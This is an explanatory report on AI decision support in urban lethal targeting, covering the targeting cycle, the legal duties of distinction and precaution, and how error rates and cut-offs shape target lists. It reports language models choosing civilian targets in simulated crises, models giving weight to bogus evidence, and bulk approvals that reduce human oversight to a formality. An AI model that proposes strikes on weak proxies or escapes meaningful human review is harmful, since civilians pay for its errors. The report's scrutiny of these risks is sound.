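# Human oversight and human judgement in AI-assisted lethal targeting, especially in cities

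## How a strike is decided and where AI enters

Targeting is how an armed force chooses what to attack and which weapon to use. Analysts, planners, lawyers, weapons specialists and commanders each handle part of that choice, and over roughly the past decade armed forces have given more of this work to software. AI has become integral to modernising targeting in the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The US military already uses an AI targeting platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in all its regional commands, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* reported in March 2026.

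Officials insist that people still decide. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions," CNN reported. Critics at a hearing in Washington that September raised the concern in the headline of Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Both could be right, because a person can formally make every decision without having time to check whether the target is what the screen shows. How much that matters depends on how many separate decisions a strike involves and which of them software has already shaped before a person looks.

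### One target, from suspicion to strike

Suppose an army fighting in a city suspects that its enemy keeps rockets in a garage on the ground floor of an apartment block. Families live on the three floors above, there is a bakery next door, and by eight in the morning the street is full of people. Before bombing the garage, the army has to go through the targeting cycle, which runs from setting aims and finding targets to checking them, approving the strike, carrying it out and assessing the result.

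Armed forces divide the targeting cycle differently. A study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), condenses it to four phases. The US joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), has six, and the legal scholar Dorsey uses the same six in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) to trace where AI enters. The phases overlap, and work often returns to an earlier phase as new information arrives. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine that opens the way to more AI in designating targets, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Bloomberg drew on internal documents, but the 2018 edition is public, so the garage example can follow its six phases.

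The commander of the whole force acts first, before anyone has heard of the garage. He or she sets the aim (say, to stop rocket fire on a nearby town), ranks the kinds of target, and decides how certain identification must be and who may approve what. An order to put rocket stores first already affects this street, because it sends analysts looking for places like it. AI does little at this stage so far. Blanchard and Bruun regard serious machine support for setting aims at this level as more aspiration than fact, though wargaming software may influence those aims indirectly.

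Then analysts develop the target. One of them nominates the garage and opens an electronic folder for intelligence on what the building is, what it does for the enemy and how it connects to other sites. Once the folder meets a set standard, the garage goes on a list of candidates. US doctrine then allows for vetting, in which intelligence agencies check whether the place is really what the analysts believe. Vetting is optional and is reserved for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or that may serve civilians as well as fighters, which a garage under flats plainly does. The commander can proceed despite the agencies' doubts. Next, a board validates the target by confirming that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may shoot. A validated garage joins the joint target list, or a restricted list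 if there are conditions on how to attack it. Staff also keep a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. Finally, a component of the force, usually the one that wants the strike, nominates the garage for a given period, and the commander approves a ranked list that may contain more targets than there are aircraft to hit them.

Most AI now used for targeting works in this phase. Software can flag odd changes in satellite pictures, translate intercepted messages, link phones to people and rank what it finds, and in some armies it reportedly proposes the targets itself. The analyst who opens the folder may therefore be looking at the garage only because a program picked it out of thousands of buildings, and no one discusses the buildings it passed over.

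Weapons specialists work out how to destroy the validated garage. They choose the aimpoint, a position measured in three dimensions, and compare munitions. A smaller bomb might wreck the rockets and leave the upper floors standing, or it might set the rockets off. The specialists also estimate how many civilians each option would harm. An American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition, and Blanchard and Bruun cite suggestions that AI could improve estimates of civilian harm, for instance by mapping the pipes and cables a city depends on. Dorsey warns that people tend to anchor on the first estimate they see, so a machine's casualty figure may still influence the commander's judgement after new information should have replaced it.

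The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then decides whether to strike and assigns a unit. Dorsey places the main weighing of civilian lives against military gain at this stage. Under US doctrine, "sensitive" targets, including those with a high probability of civilian harm or political damage, go to the defence secretary or the president. Software can lay out and compare courses of action, and may mark one as the best.

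In the execution phase, an aircrew or drone team finds the building, confirms that it is the right one, looks at the street and either fires or holds fire. AI can track a vehicle, recognise objects in drone footage, or alert operators when a wanted person's phone reaches a certain address. But it cannot shorten the time needed to observe civilians' routines. Stewart and Hinds (2023), both advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), point out in *Algorithms of war* that armies learn when civilians come and go by watching them, and that this cannot be rushed. They cite the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The general in charge of the region said afterwards that his forces had lacked the time to study these routines. Older footage would not have helped much, since the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people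 moved throughout the city.

The last step is assessment. Analysts judge whether the strike worked, whether to repeat it and who else it hurt. AI can compare images from before and after the strike and help with the report. If the bomb hit and nothing else exploded, there may have been no rockets in the garage, and someone should notice that at this stage. Dorsey stresses that commanders need what they learn from the assessment for the next strike. An unrecorded error may also end up in the data the software uses.

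All of this describes deliberate targeting, where the garage is on a target list. If trucks pull up tonight and men start loading crates, the army switches to dynamic targeting, which is for fleeting or unexpected targets and usually happens within the current day. *JP 3-60* sets the same general standard of rigour for both but accepts less detail when time is short. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, shows how such a case might unfold. Software has flagged a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a message that a machine translates as "launching soon", and no translator is on duty. A profiling system has scored the phone's owner seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. The story is invented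 to make a point, so the three minutes is not evidence of how long real reviews take. But each tool in it exists, and the rushed review follows from the doctrine's acceptance of less detail when time is short.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Every system that helped with the garage was a decision-support system, meaning software that gives people information or recommendations while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. It need not contain AI (some writers count landmines), but the current debate is mostly about weapons that use machine learning to operate in disorderly places such as cities.

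Support systems and autonomous weapons differ in what happens after a mistake. Suppose the machine produces a false positive, marking a civilian person or object as a military target. If a support system mislabels the garage, nobody is harmed until a person believes it and acts. If a drone circling the district with instructions to attack rocket trucks mistakes the bakery's van for one, it attacks without any further human decision. People made the decision that covered the van in advance and in general terms, when they set the type of target, the area and the length of the flight. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safety with an autonomous weapon depends on those limits and on someone's ability to interrupt it, while safety with a support system depends on whether users can challenge, correct or reject a wrong answer.

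The two categories overlap in practice. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has found, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages by itself. The same hardware can therefore fall into either category, depending on its setting. The Pentagon's definitions also leave the boundary unclear. A weapon that is able and permitted to select and engage targets without human intervention counts as fully autonomous, but a semi-autonomous one may still engage a "discrete group of potential targets". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that it is unclear how the department reads that phrase. It could cover a drone sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, where a person chose the formation and the drone chose which tank to hit.

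Bulk approval further blurs the line between a support system and an autonomous weapon, even when the software stays the same. Say the software proposes a hundred buildings a day, including our garage, and an officer has an hour to review them, or thirty-six seconds each. The officer can see that the folder is complete and that the address is not on the no-strike list, but can't tell whether there are rockets behind the door. If the officer approves them all, the same buildings are struck as if the software had ordered the strikes itself. Blanchard and Bruun call this using a support system as a "de facto" autonomous weapon, with only nominal oversight. A high approval rate does not prove that oversight is nominal, since a very good list would also have a high approval rate. The better test is whether the reviewer had the means to spot a bad target and the authority to refuse it.

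### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene.

With a human in the loop, the circling drone finds a truck and waits for permission, and if no answer comes, it does not attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is distracted or unsure has in effect consented. With the human out of the loop, jamming may have cut the radio link, which is one reason armies want autonomous weapons. Patriot's manual mode keeps a human in the loop, while its auto-fire mode puts the human on the loop, provided that someone is watching and still has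 time to act. The revised American doctrine reportedly provides for "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (quoted in Wondrasek, 2026, *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*), which describes a human on the loop.

These terms describe only a person's place in the final step. The officer with thirty-six seconds per building is in the loop, and so is a commander who has studied the garage for a week. For this reason, governments have mostly used other language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the British phrase "meaningful human control" with the American standard, which concerns the judgement that commanders and operators can exercise. Meaningful human control requires that people have enough understanding, time and power to determine the use of force and to answer for it.

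### The legal duties

The rules for attacks are mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It had 175 parties by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party. Customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice, reduces the importance of who has joined. The ICRC explains in its casebook that customary law has parallel rules on the conduct of hostilities, which apply in civil wars as well as wars between states.

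*Distinction*, set out in Article 48, is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians as such. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A garage full of rockets easily qualifies, but it very probably stops qualifying once the rockets are gone and it holds a taxi.

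Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article sets a percentage for how much doubt is enough. If a program reports an 80 per cent chance that a building contains rockets, somebody still has to decide whether the remaining 20 per cent counts as doubt under the treaty.

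*Proportionality* applies even when the rockets are certainly there. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Whether a strike is lawful under this rule depends on what the attacker should reasonably have expected beforehand, even if the actual harm is greater because a family came home early or smaller because the flats happened to be empty.

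*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, and Article 57 places them on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning unless circumstances rule it out. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive, so a decision that was right when it was made may need reversing minutes later. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* explains that Article 58 also obliges defenders to protect the civilians under their own control. An enemy that stores rockets under occupied homes may well be breaking that rule, but under Article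 51 its breach does not release the attacker from its own duties.

Words like "feasible" and "excessive" are open to interpretation. Queguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2006, held that the rules on precautions are still clear standards of conduct, and that their flexible wording allows for the mistakes and misjudgements that war makes inevitable. Lawyers interpret these words using the standard of the reasonable military commander, which Dorsey describes as what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information known at the time. This standard allows for honest mistakes, but it does not excuse a commander who ignored evident information. Stewart and Hinds add that commanders must draw on information from all the sources available to them.

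AI makes that standard harder to apply. If the software was wrong about the garage, the commander's defence is that relying on it was reasonable. Whether it was depends on what the commander knew about the software's error rate and how much time there was to check. CNN found that the law makes commanders responsible but sets no explicit limit on where in the process AI may be used. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that commanders may rely on automated tools in their legal assessments and that this reliance has limits, but where those limits lie is unsettled.

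### Three meanings of "human judgement"

Nearly everyone in this debate wants to preserve human judgement, but they mean different things by it. Some mean *establishing facts*, such as whether there are rockets in a garage or how many people sleep upstairs. These questions have true answers whether or not anyone finds them, and a better sensor or longer observation can bring an army closer to those answers.

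Others mean *weighing values*. Suppose it is established that a strike would destroy forty rockets and probably kill a family of five. More photographs would not settle whether that harm is excessive. Dorsey argues that the assessment cannot be reduced to arithmetic fixed in advance, and that it is meant to be difficult for commanders because of what is at stake.

A third group means *taking responsibility*, in the sense that an identifiable person made the choice, could have refused, and can be questioned or punished for it afterwards. Stewart and Hinds quote the US military's law of war manual to this effect: "it is persons who must comply with the law of war".

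Establishing the facts, weighing the values and taking responsibility are separate tasks, and one person need not do all three. A commander can accept full responsibility for a strike while relying on a machine for every fact about it, and an analyst who knows the street better than anyone may have no say in the decision. Arguments go wrong when they confuse these tasks. Evidence that software recognises trucks more accurately than tired people do is relevant to establishing the facts, but not to deciding whether five deaths are too many. Similarly, the fact that nobody can put a program on trial matters for responsibility, but doesn't show whether the program would have killed fewer people. The tasks also overlap. How sure an officer must be before bombing the garage seems like a factual question, but the answer depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The following sections examine which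 of these tasks a machine can do.

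## How software turns data into a proposed target

Target-proposing software turns records about a place and its people into a list of buildings or names, often with a score beside each. Several programs run in sequence, each using the previous one's output, so an early error can reach the final list and be mistaken for fact. The legal scholar Wolf (2025) notes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that reliable descriptions of these systems are scarce. Most of what outsiders know comes from product demonstrations, interviews and internal documents that reached reporters.

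Suppose the bakery beside the suspected rocket garage employs a delivery driver. He parks outside before dawn, carries a phone that his cousin registered, and takes delivery orders from many people in the district, including a few fighters.

### From sensor to screen

The software takes in satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted calls and messages, phone locations, street-camera footage, and databases of phone owners, buildings and known fighters. It places all of this on one map, with times attached. There is too much data for people to go through unaided. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* also reports that the American Maven system drew on 179 data sources in one regional command in 2024.

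The software puts old records on the map along with new ones. In 2026, a strike hit a school in Iran. The school had used its building since at least 2016, but a US Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the site as military, according to Guardian reporting summarised by the news site The Slop. Satellite images showed a wall between the school and the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. It remains unclear what part Maven played in putting the school on a target list.

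Combining sources can also make weak evidence look strong. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, describes a scenario in which someone mentions on Telegram that a missile launcher passed their house, and Maven matches the remark with satellite data on emissions from military radios. The match is useful if both relate to the same launcher, but a false rumour and an unrelated army radio in the same district could produce a similar match.

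Next, object-detection software searches the pictures. It draws a box around part of the image and adds a label such as "truck" and usually a confidence figure. Engineers train the program on images that people have labelled, rather than writing rules for what a truck looks like, and it adjusts until its labels match theirs. If the labellers marked every long tube on a pickup as a rocket, the program will also label pipes on a plumber's van as rockets. It may also fail when the setting changes, for instance from open desert to a street with awnings and parked cars. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, gives the example of fighters misusing one ambulance, after which a system might treat all ambulances as legitimate targets. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025)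 includes alerting the user to weak or ambiguous results as part of reliability. Software that shows only a box and the word "truck" doesn't provide that alert.

Other programs use data on phones, faces, vehicles and online accounts to identify people by name and map their patterns of movement. In Airwars's fictional case, a phone crosses a geofence, a boundary the army has drawn around a site on the map, and telecoms records supply the owner's name. For the bakery driver's phone, the records would name his cousin. Families share phones and pass them on, so the owner on record may not be the person carrying the phone.

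Recent AI models do this linking quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes the AI company's tests of how people might misuse such models. In one test, models read simulated social media posts and had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and whether that person was of interest. A typical case ran to 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours to read, and the best model finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. Locating people was harder. With ordinary photographs, the best model's median error was 37 kilometres. It placed 24 per cent of the photographs within one kilometre, but a kilometre in a city can cover thousands of homes. Two other models placed a Cape Town pub in New Zealand and Australia, because a more famous pub in New Zealand has the same name.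 An army would add phone and camera data that these models lacked, so its errors should be smaller.

Intercepted speech has to be transcribed and translated before software can score it. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker reported in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (2025) that an Israeli intelligence officer described targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model Whisper can invent words nobody spoke, including violent ones. The Israeli military told the reporters that its AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy". It also says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but listening to the original recording takes an extra step.

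A scoring program then combines these features into a number for each person. Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxy features that only tend to go with membership. A uniform is a very good proxy, but fighters in cities seldom wear one, so the software adds up many weak proxies. Media accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system said to score most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100, say its features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address. Those accounts are disputed, but the features show how weak proxies can mislead, because people who have fled bombed homes also change address. If the list of "known fighters" used to train the program includes clerks who work for the same organisation, the program will tend to give other clerks high scores too.

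The software would rate the driver as suspicious because he visits a suspected weapons site every morning, uses a phone in another man's name, calls fighters and drives past their houses. Three of these four apparent pieces of evidence have the same innocent cause, which is that he delivers bread.

People who score above a set cut-off become candidates, and another program ranks them, perhaps by importance or by how soon the chance to strike will pass. CSIS reports that a Maven user can select a detected target on screen and compare the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The ranking only orders the candidates, so the top name on a poor list may still be a civilian. Uncertainty also accumulates. If the phone record, the translation, the face match and the object label are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right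 only 81 per cent of the time.

The army still has to find the person it has listed. Wolf points out that a soldier who meets someone in the field usually has to determine one thing, either whether the person is a fighter or whether he is the particular man the soldier is looking for. A system that works from records has to determine both, at different times. It may correctly classify a man as a fighter and then direct the strike to his phone while his sister is borrowing it.

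### How many of the flags are right

The reliability of a list depends on how rare fighters are, as well as on the software. Let *b* be the share of adults who are fighters, *c* the share of fighters the system catches and *w* the share of civilians it wrongly flags. Then:

Share of flags that are right = (*b* × *c*) ÷ [(*b* × *c*) + ((1 − *b*) × *w*)]

In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 adults, 2 per cent, or 20,000, are fighters. The software correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters (18,000 people) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 980,000 civilians (9,800 people). About 35 per cent of the 27,800 names on its list therefore belong to civilians. The share is this high, even though the software wrongly flags so few civilians, because the city has 49 civilians for every fighter. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of civilians, the list would include 980 of them, or about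 5 per cent of the names.

People use "false positive rate" to mean either the share of civilians whom the system flags, which is 1 per cent here, or the share of flags that are wrong, which is 35 per cent. Wolf means the second. An official who hears "a 1 per cent false positive rate" and concludes that 99 of every 100 names on the list are fighters is mistaken, because only about 65 are.

The share of flags that are correct also changes when the army moves the system elsewhere. In a city of the same size where only 0.2 per cent of adults are fighters, the same software, with the same 1 per cent error rate for civilians, would flag 1,800 fighters and 9,980 civilians, so only 15 per cent of its flags would be correct.

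A system that requires many matching indicators can still flag innocent people by chance. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system that monitors 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each indicator, and so matches five on average. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000. In a city of one million innocent people, it would flag about 226.

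The number of false alerts rises steeply with exposure. If innocent people match each indicator twice as often, the same formula gives more than 80,000 false alerts. Doubling the number of indicators without changing the threshold has a similar effect. A person who lives among fighters, as the bakery driver does, is hundreds of times more likely to be flagged by coincidence than someone across town with half his exposure. Pollanen's system only counts matches, whereas a real one would probably give some indicators more weight than others. His figures therefore illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate any army's error rate.

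Nobody can judge a list without knowing *b* and *w* for the city in question. This does not prove that software does worse than people. Analysts working by hand also have to find a small number of fighters among many civilians, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a machine-assisted method must produce more wrong flags.

### Who chooses the cut-off

Somebody has to choose the minimum score that puts a person on the list, such as seven out of ten. Every threshold will miss some fighters or include some civilians. In an example from Wolf, 99 per cent of people who show every proxy feature are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every feature. Requiring only 90 per cent of the features identifies more fighters but also includes more civilians.

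The table applies this to the city of one million. The middle row shows the system worked through above, and the other two rows use invented figures for a stricter and a looser cut-off.

| Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Flags that are right | Fighters missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict (50% of fighters, 0.05% of civilians) | 10,000 | 490 | 95% | 10,000 |
| Middle (90% of fighters, 1% of civilians) | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% | 2,000 |
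| Loose (97% of fighters, 5% of civilians) | 19,400 | 49,000 | 28% | 600 |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one adds 8,000 fighters and 9,310 civilians, so most of the people added are civilians, even though most people on the whole list are fighters. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 28 civilians for each additional fighter. A reviewer may reject these proposed targets, but the cut-off determines how many civilians' files reach the reviewer.

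Choosing a row means deciding how many wrongly flagged civilians are acceptable for each fighter found, which the data cannot determine. The legal presumption of civilian status sets no percentage, so in practice the cut-off does. An engineer may have set it months earlier, or a commander may lower it because the target list has run short. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) warn in *Testing the Limits* that turning context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds can narrow commanders' judgement and steer them towards the machine's choice. That is a real danger if commanders see only the score, but those who know the expected errors at each setting can at least make an informed choice.

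Wolf's first possible precaution is therefore to measure how often the flags are wrong. An army can then judge what further checks would gain. Halving the errors spares 20 people in every 200 flagged if 20% of flags are wrong, but only one if 1% are wrong. The error rate is hard to measure because learning whether a flagged person really was a fighter takes independent investigation, and a strike can destroy much of the evidence.

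### What language models add

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can supplement all these steps. CSIS describes models that answer analysts' questions in plain language, search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help develop courses of action. During the planning of the 2026 attack on Iran, Anthropic's model Claude suggested hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates, according to The Jerusalem Post. The news site NoonPost says the system also provides a preliminary legal justification for a strike. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators have exaggerated Claude's part and that Maven, the system into which Claude is integrated, is more important. These accounts are compatible if Claude mostly arranged and explained what other programs had found.

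The way software arranges and explains data can also mislead. A model might summarise the driver's file as follows: "Subject makes regular pre-dawn visits to a suspected weapons site, uses a phone registered to another individual and maintains contact with known fighters." Every clause is true, but together they read like a case against him. The summary omits that he delivers bread, because no sensor recorded it.

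Language models present even wrong answers in fluent, confident and well-structured prose, as Küsters and Conradie (2026) observe in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*. People often take clumsy writing as a sign of careless work, but they can't rely on that sign with these models. An untrained operator will struggle to tell a sound recommendation from a plausible invention, and trained readers may struggle too. When the US Army War College gave several commercial models its oral examination, no faculty member failed any of them.

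The models themselves can give too much weight to evidence that only looks rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models message threads in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a company's customer retention, and asked for a single estimate. In some threads, one source backed its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for its sample. The models nearly always spotted the flaw when they reviewed that claim alone. When they read it within the thread, the impossible statistics still added about 74 per cent as much to the source's influence as valid ones did. One model described the figure as suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the source significant weight. Instructions naming the exact checks to run led some models to give the impossible statistics less weight, but those models generally gave valid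 statistics less weight too.

The 74 per cent is not an estimate for targeting, because the threads were about business and public health and newer models have since come out. But an intelligence summary, like those threads, must reach one answer from several conflicting reports. Because the models did much better with a claim on its own, it would make sense to have them examine each item in a file before they combine any.

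Labelling a source as unreliable may not stop it from influencing a language model. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions together with a predictor's answer. Both moved substantially towards that answer even when the prompt listed the predictor's accuracy as chance level or zero. An informant whom analysts have marked as worthless could still influence a model's summary.

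Asking the same model again is a poor way to check its answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that separate answers often agreed because they repeated the same error, although a model's stated confidence did provide some information. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) suggests a more useful check. It argues that if a conclusion changes when the same problem is framed differently, something other than the evidence is driving it. An analyst could ask the model whether the driver's file fits a courier for the fighters, then ask separately whether it fits a tradesman. If the model agrees both times, the file does not show which he is.

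The choice of model can also affect which targets are proposed. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose the targets. All three models tested selected some civilian targets, but LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Those models are now old, and they were making decisions in a game rather than advising an officer. Even so, the nearly fourfold difference means that an army's choice of supplier may affect how often civilian sites appear among its proposed targets.

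Few buyers could find this out from the developers' own tests. Shoker and Dorsey report that the tests companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover military decision support or the law of war. The Pentagon says that one AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified that figure, and it does not measure how often the information was right.

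## Telling fighters from civilians in a city

A reviewer can learn from the bakery driver's file where his phone has been and whom it has called, but not whether he is a fighter. Looking at him may not settle the question either, because fighters in cities mostly dress like everyone else. In open country, soldiers can often judge by position and equipment, since almost anyone in a trench behind a machine gun is a fighter. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, legal guidance from 2009, explains that people seldom join irregular armed groups formally, and that a person's tie to one may rest on choice, forced recruitment or family. An army could therefore know who is related to whom without knowing who fights.

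Walls also hide much of the evidence that would help tell fighters from civilians. A drone above a building shows the roof and the street but not the people inside. A basement may hold ammunition or thirty people sheltering from the bombing, and the two look alike from the air. Soldiers on foot can see only as far as the next corner, so a stranger may first appear twenty metres away, leaving them a few seconds to decide whether he is a fighter.

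It is also hard to tell why someone enters a building with several uses. If a garage where rockets are stored shares an entrance with a bakery and flats, a man who goes in every evening could be going to the garage or visiting his mother. A phone location accurate to ten metres doesn't show which door he took inside.

Fighting also drives people from their homes and changes their habits. Families sleep in shops and classrooms, move at night with heavy bags, and crowd into relatives' flats. Old footage is a poor guide to such a city, as the Americans found in Kabul in 2021. Where women and children have left and men have stayed to guard the property, an ordinary street can look like a fighting position. Viveros Álvarez warns that gender bias in a system's data could lead it to treat all civilian men as fighters, and that it might mark someone as a target just for having gone to the same school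 as one. Marijan points out in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that faster targeting also spreads mistakes faster, and that civilians in dense cities are often the first to suffer from them.

### What makes a person a lawful target

Rules of engagement often require "positive identification", which Viveros Álvarez describes as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. In a war against an irregular group, a person can become a legitimate target in two ways.

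One way a person can stop being a civilian is by belonging to an armed group's fighting wing. The ICRC counts as members only people with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves taking part in the fighting. Recruiters, fundraisers, propagandists and weapons smugglers who do nothing more remain civilians, though a court may punish them.

The other is to commit a specific hostile act while still a civilian, which lawyers call direct participation in hostilities. Under the ICRC's test, the act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects. It must cause that harm in one step, or form an integral part of an operation that does. Its purpose must also be to help one side by harming the other. The bakery driver clearly does not meet this test, even if he knows that fighters eat his bread,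 because feeding troops harms the enemy only indirectly. If he used the same van to carry ammunition to a gun in action, he would almost certainly be taking a direct part. Driving ammunition from a factory to a port would not count, although the truck itself would be a lawful target.

A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack only while doing so, which includes preparing for the act and travelling to and from it. Someone who fights now and then therefore repeatedly loses and regains protection. The ICRC extends the presumption of civilian status to cases where it is unclear whether an act counts as direct participation.

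The treaties do not define direct participation, and the ICRC's definition does not bind armies. Krebsbach (2017) objects in *Totality of the Circumstances* that the definition gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity. Even the experts the ICRC consulted disagreed about people who build improvised bombs. Some saw them as factory workers, whom an enemy may not target, and others as people preparing an attack. Software that labels someone a "participant" has one of these legal positions built into it, and the analyst who reads the label may not know which.

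### A person with a phone

A man with a phone on a balcony above an army patrol is taking a direct part in hostilities if he is telling a mortar team where the patrol is. The ICRC says the same of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who phones targeting information to an attacking air force, and of one of several lookouts at an ambush, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. Its experts also discussed a woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the enemy where they were. They judged her case by how important her information was to the attack.

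Sensors can show when and where a man used his phone, which number he reached and, if the army intercepts the call, what he said. But "they're at the corner now" could help a mortar crew correct its aim or advise a sister walking home. He may also be answering a cousin without knowing that the cousin is a fighter. The ICRC holds that civilians who are totally unaware of their part in an operation keep their protection from direct attack, such as a driver who does not know there is a bomb in his vehicle.

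A careful analyst would have someone who knows the dialect listen to the recording, find out who was on the other end, and check whether earlier calls came shortly before incoming fire. The patrol could change its route and see whether he calls again. If the army firmly controls the district, soldiers can go upstairs and detain him. The ICRC notes that this may remove the threat at no extra risk to anyone. If he has finished his call and gone in to supper, a missile strike an hour later would kill a protected civilian, unless spotting is his regular job for the group.

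### An armed guard or policeman

A rifle is easy to detect, but it is weak evidence that the person carrying it is a fighter. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) recalls that when he was a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan, men in the mountains were armed all the time because they had no police to protect their property from bandits. They weren't Taliban, and his unit could not shoot them.

Suppose an armed man stands outside the garage every night. He is taking a direct part in hostilities if his job is to defend the rockets against the army, but not if the baker pays him to keep looters away from the flour. The ICRC concedes that the distinction can be hard to draw when a guard protects a military object, since keeping thieves out of a depot is law enforcement and keeping enemy troops out is fighting. A civilian who shoots at marauding soldiers to stop a murder or a rape also keeps his protection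 from attack, because he is defending people against a crime, not helping one side win.

Police who use force against rioters or looters are generally not taking part in the hostilities either, even if they kill someone. But Additional Protocol I lets a state incorporate an armed police force into its army if it notifies the other side, which may then attack those officers just as it may attack soldiers.

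A camera can record the guard's weapon, clothes and hours, but not whom he expects to fight. Even its record of the weapon may be wrong. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) gives the example of a system that cannot distinguish a fighter with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. Many people carry shovels after an air raid. To learn whom the guard expects to fight, an intelligence officer would ask who pays him and what his orders are, and look at how he behaved when looters came and when a patrol came. If he is still at his post a week after the rockets have gone, he probably wasn't guarding them.

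### A wounded or surrendering fighter

A fighter whom soldiers could lawfully shoot a minute ago may now be protected because he is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Article 41 of Additional Protocol I applies this term to a fighter who is in the enemy's hands, who clearly shows that he intends to surrender, or whose wounds leave him unconscious or unable to defend himself. He must also refrain from any hostile act and not try to escape, so a wounded man who keeps firing can still be attacked. The ICRC adds that retreating does not count as surrendering. Soldiers must stop an attack already under way once it becomes clear that the person is *hors de combat*.

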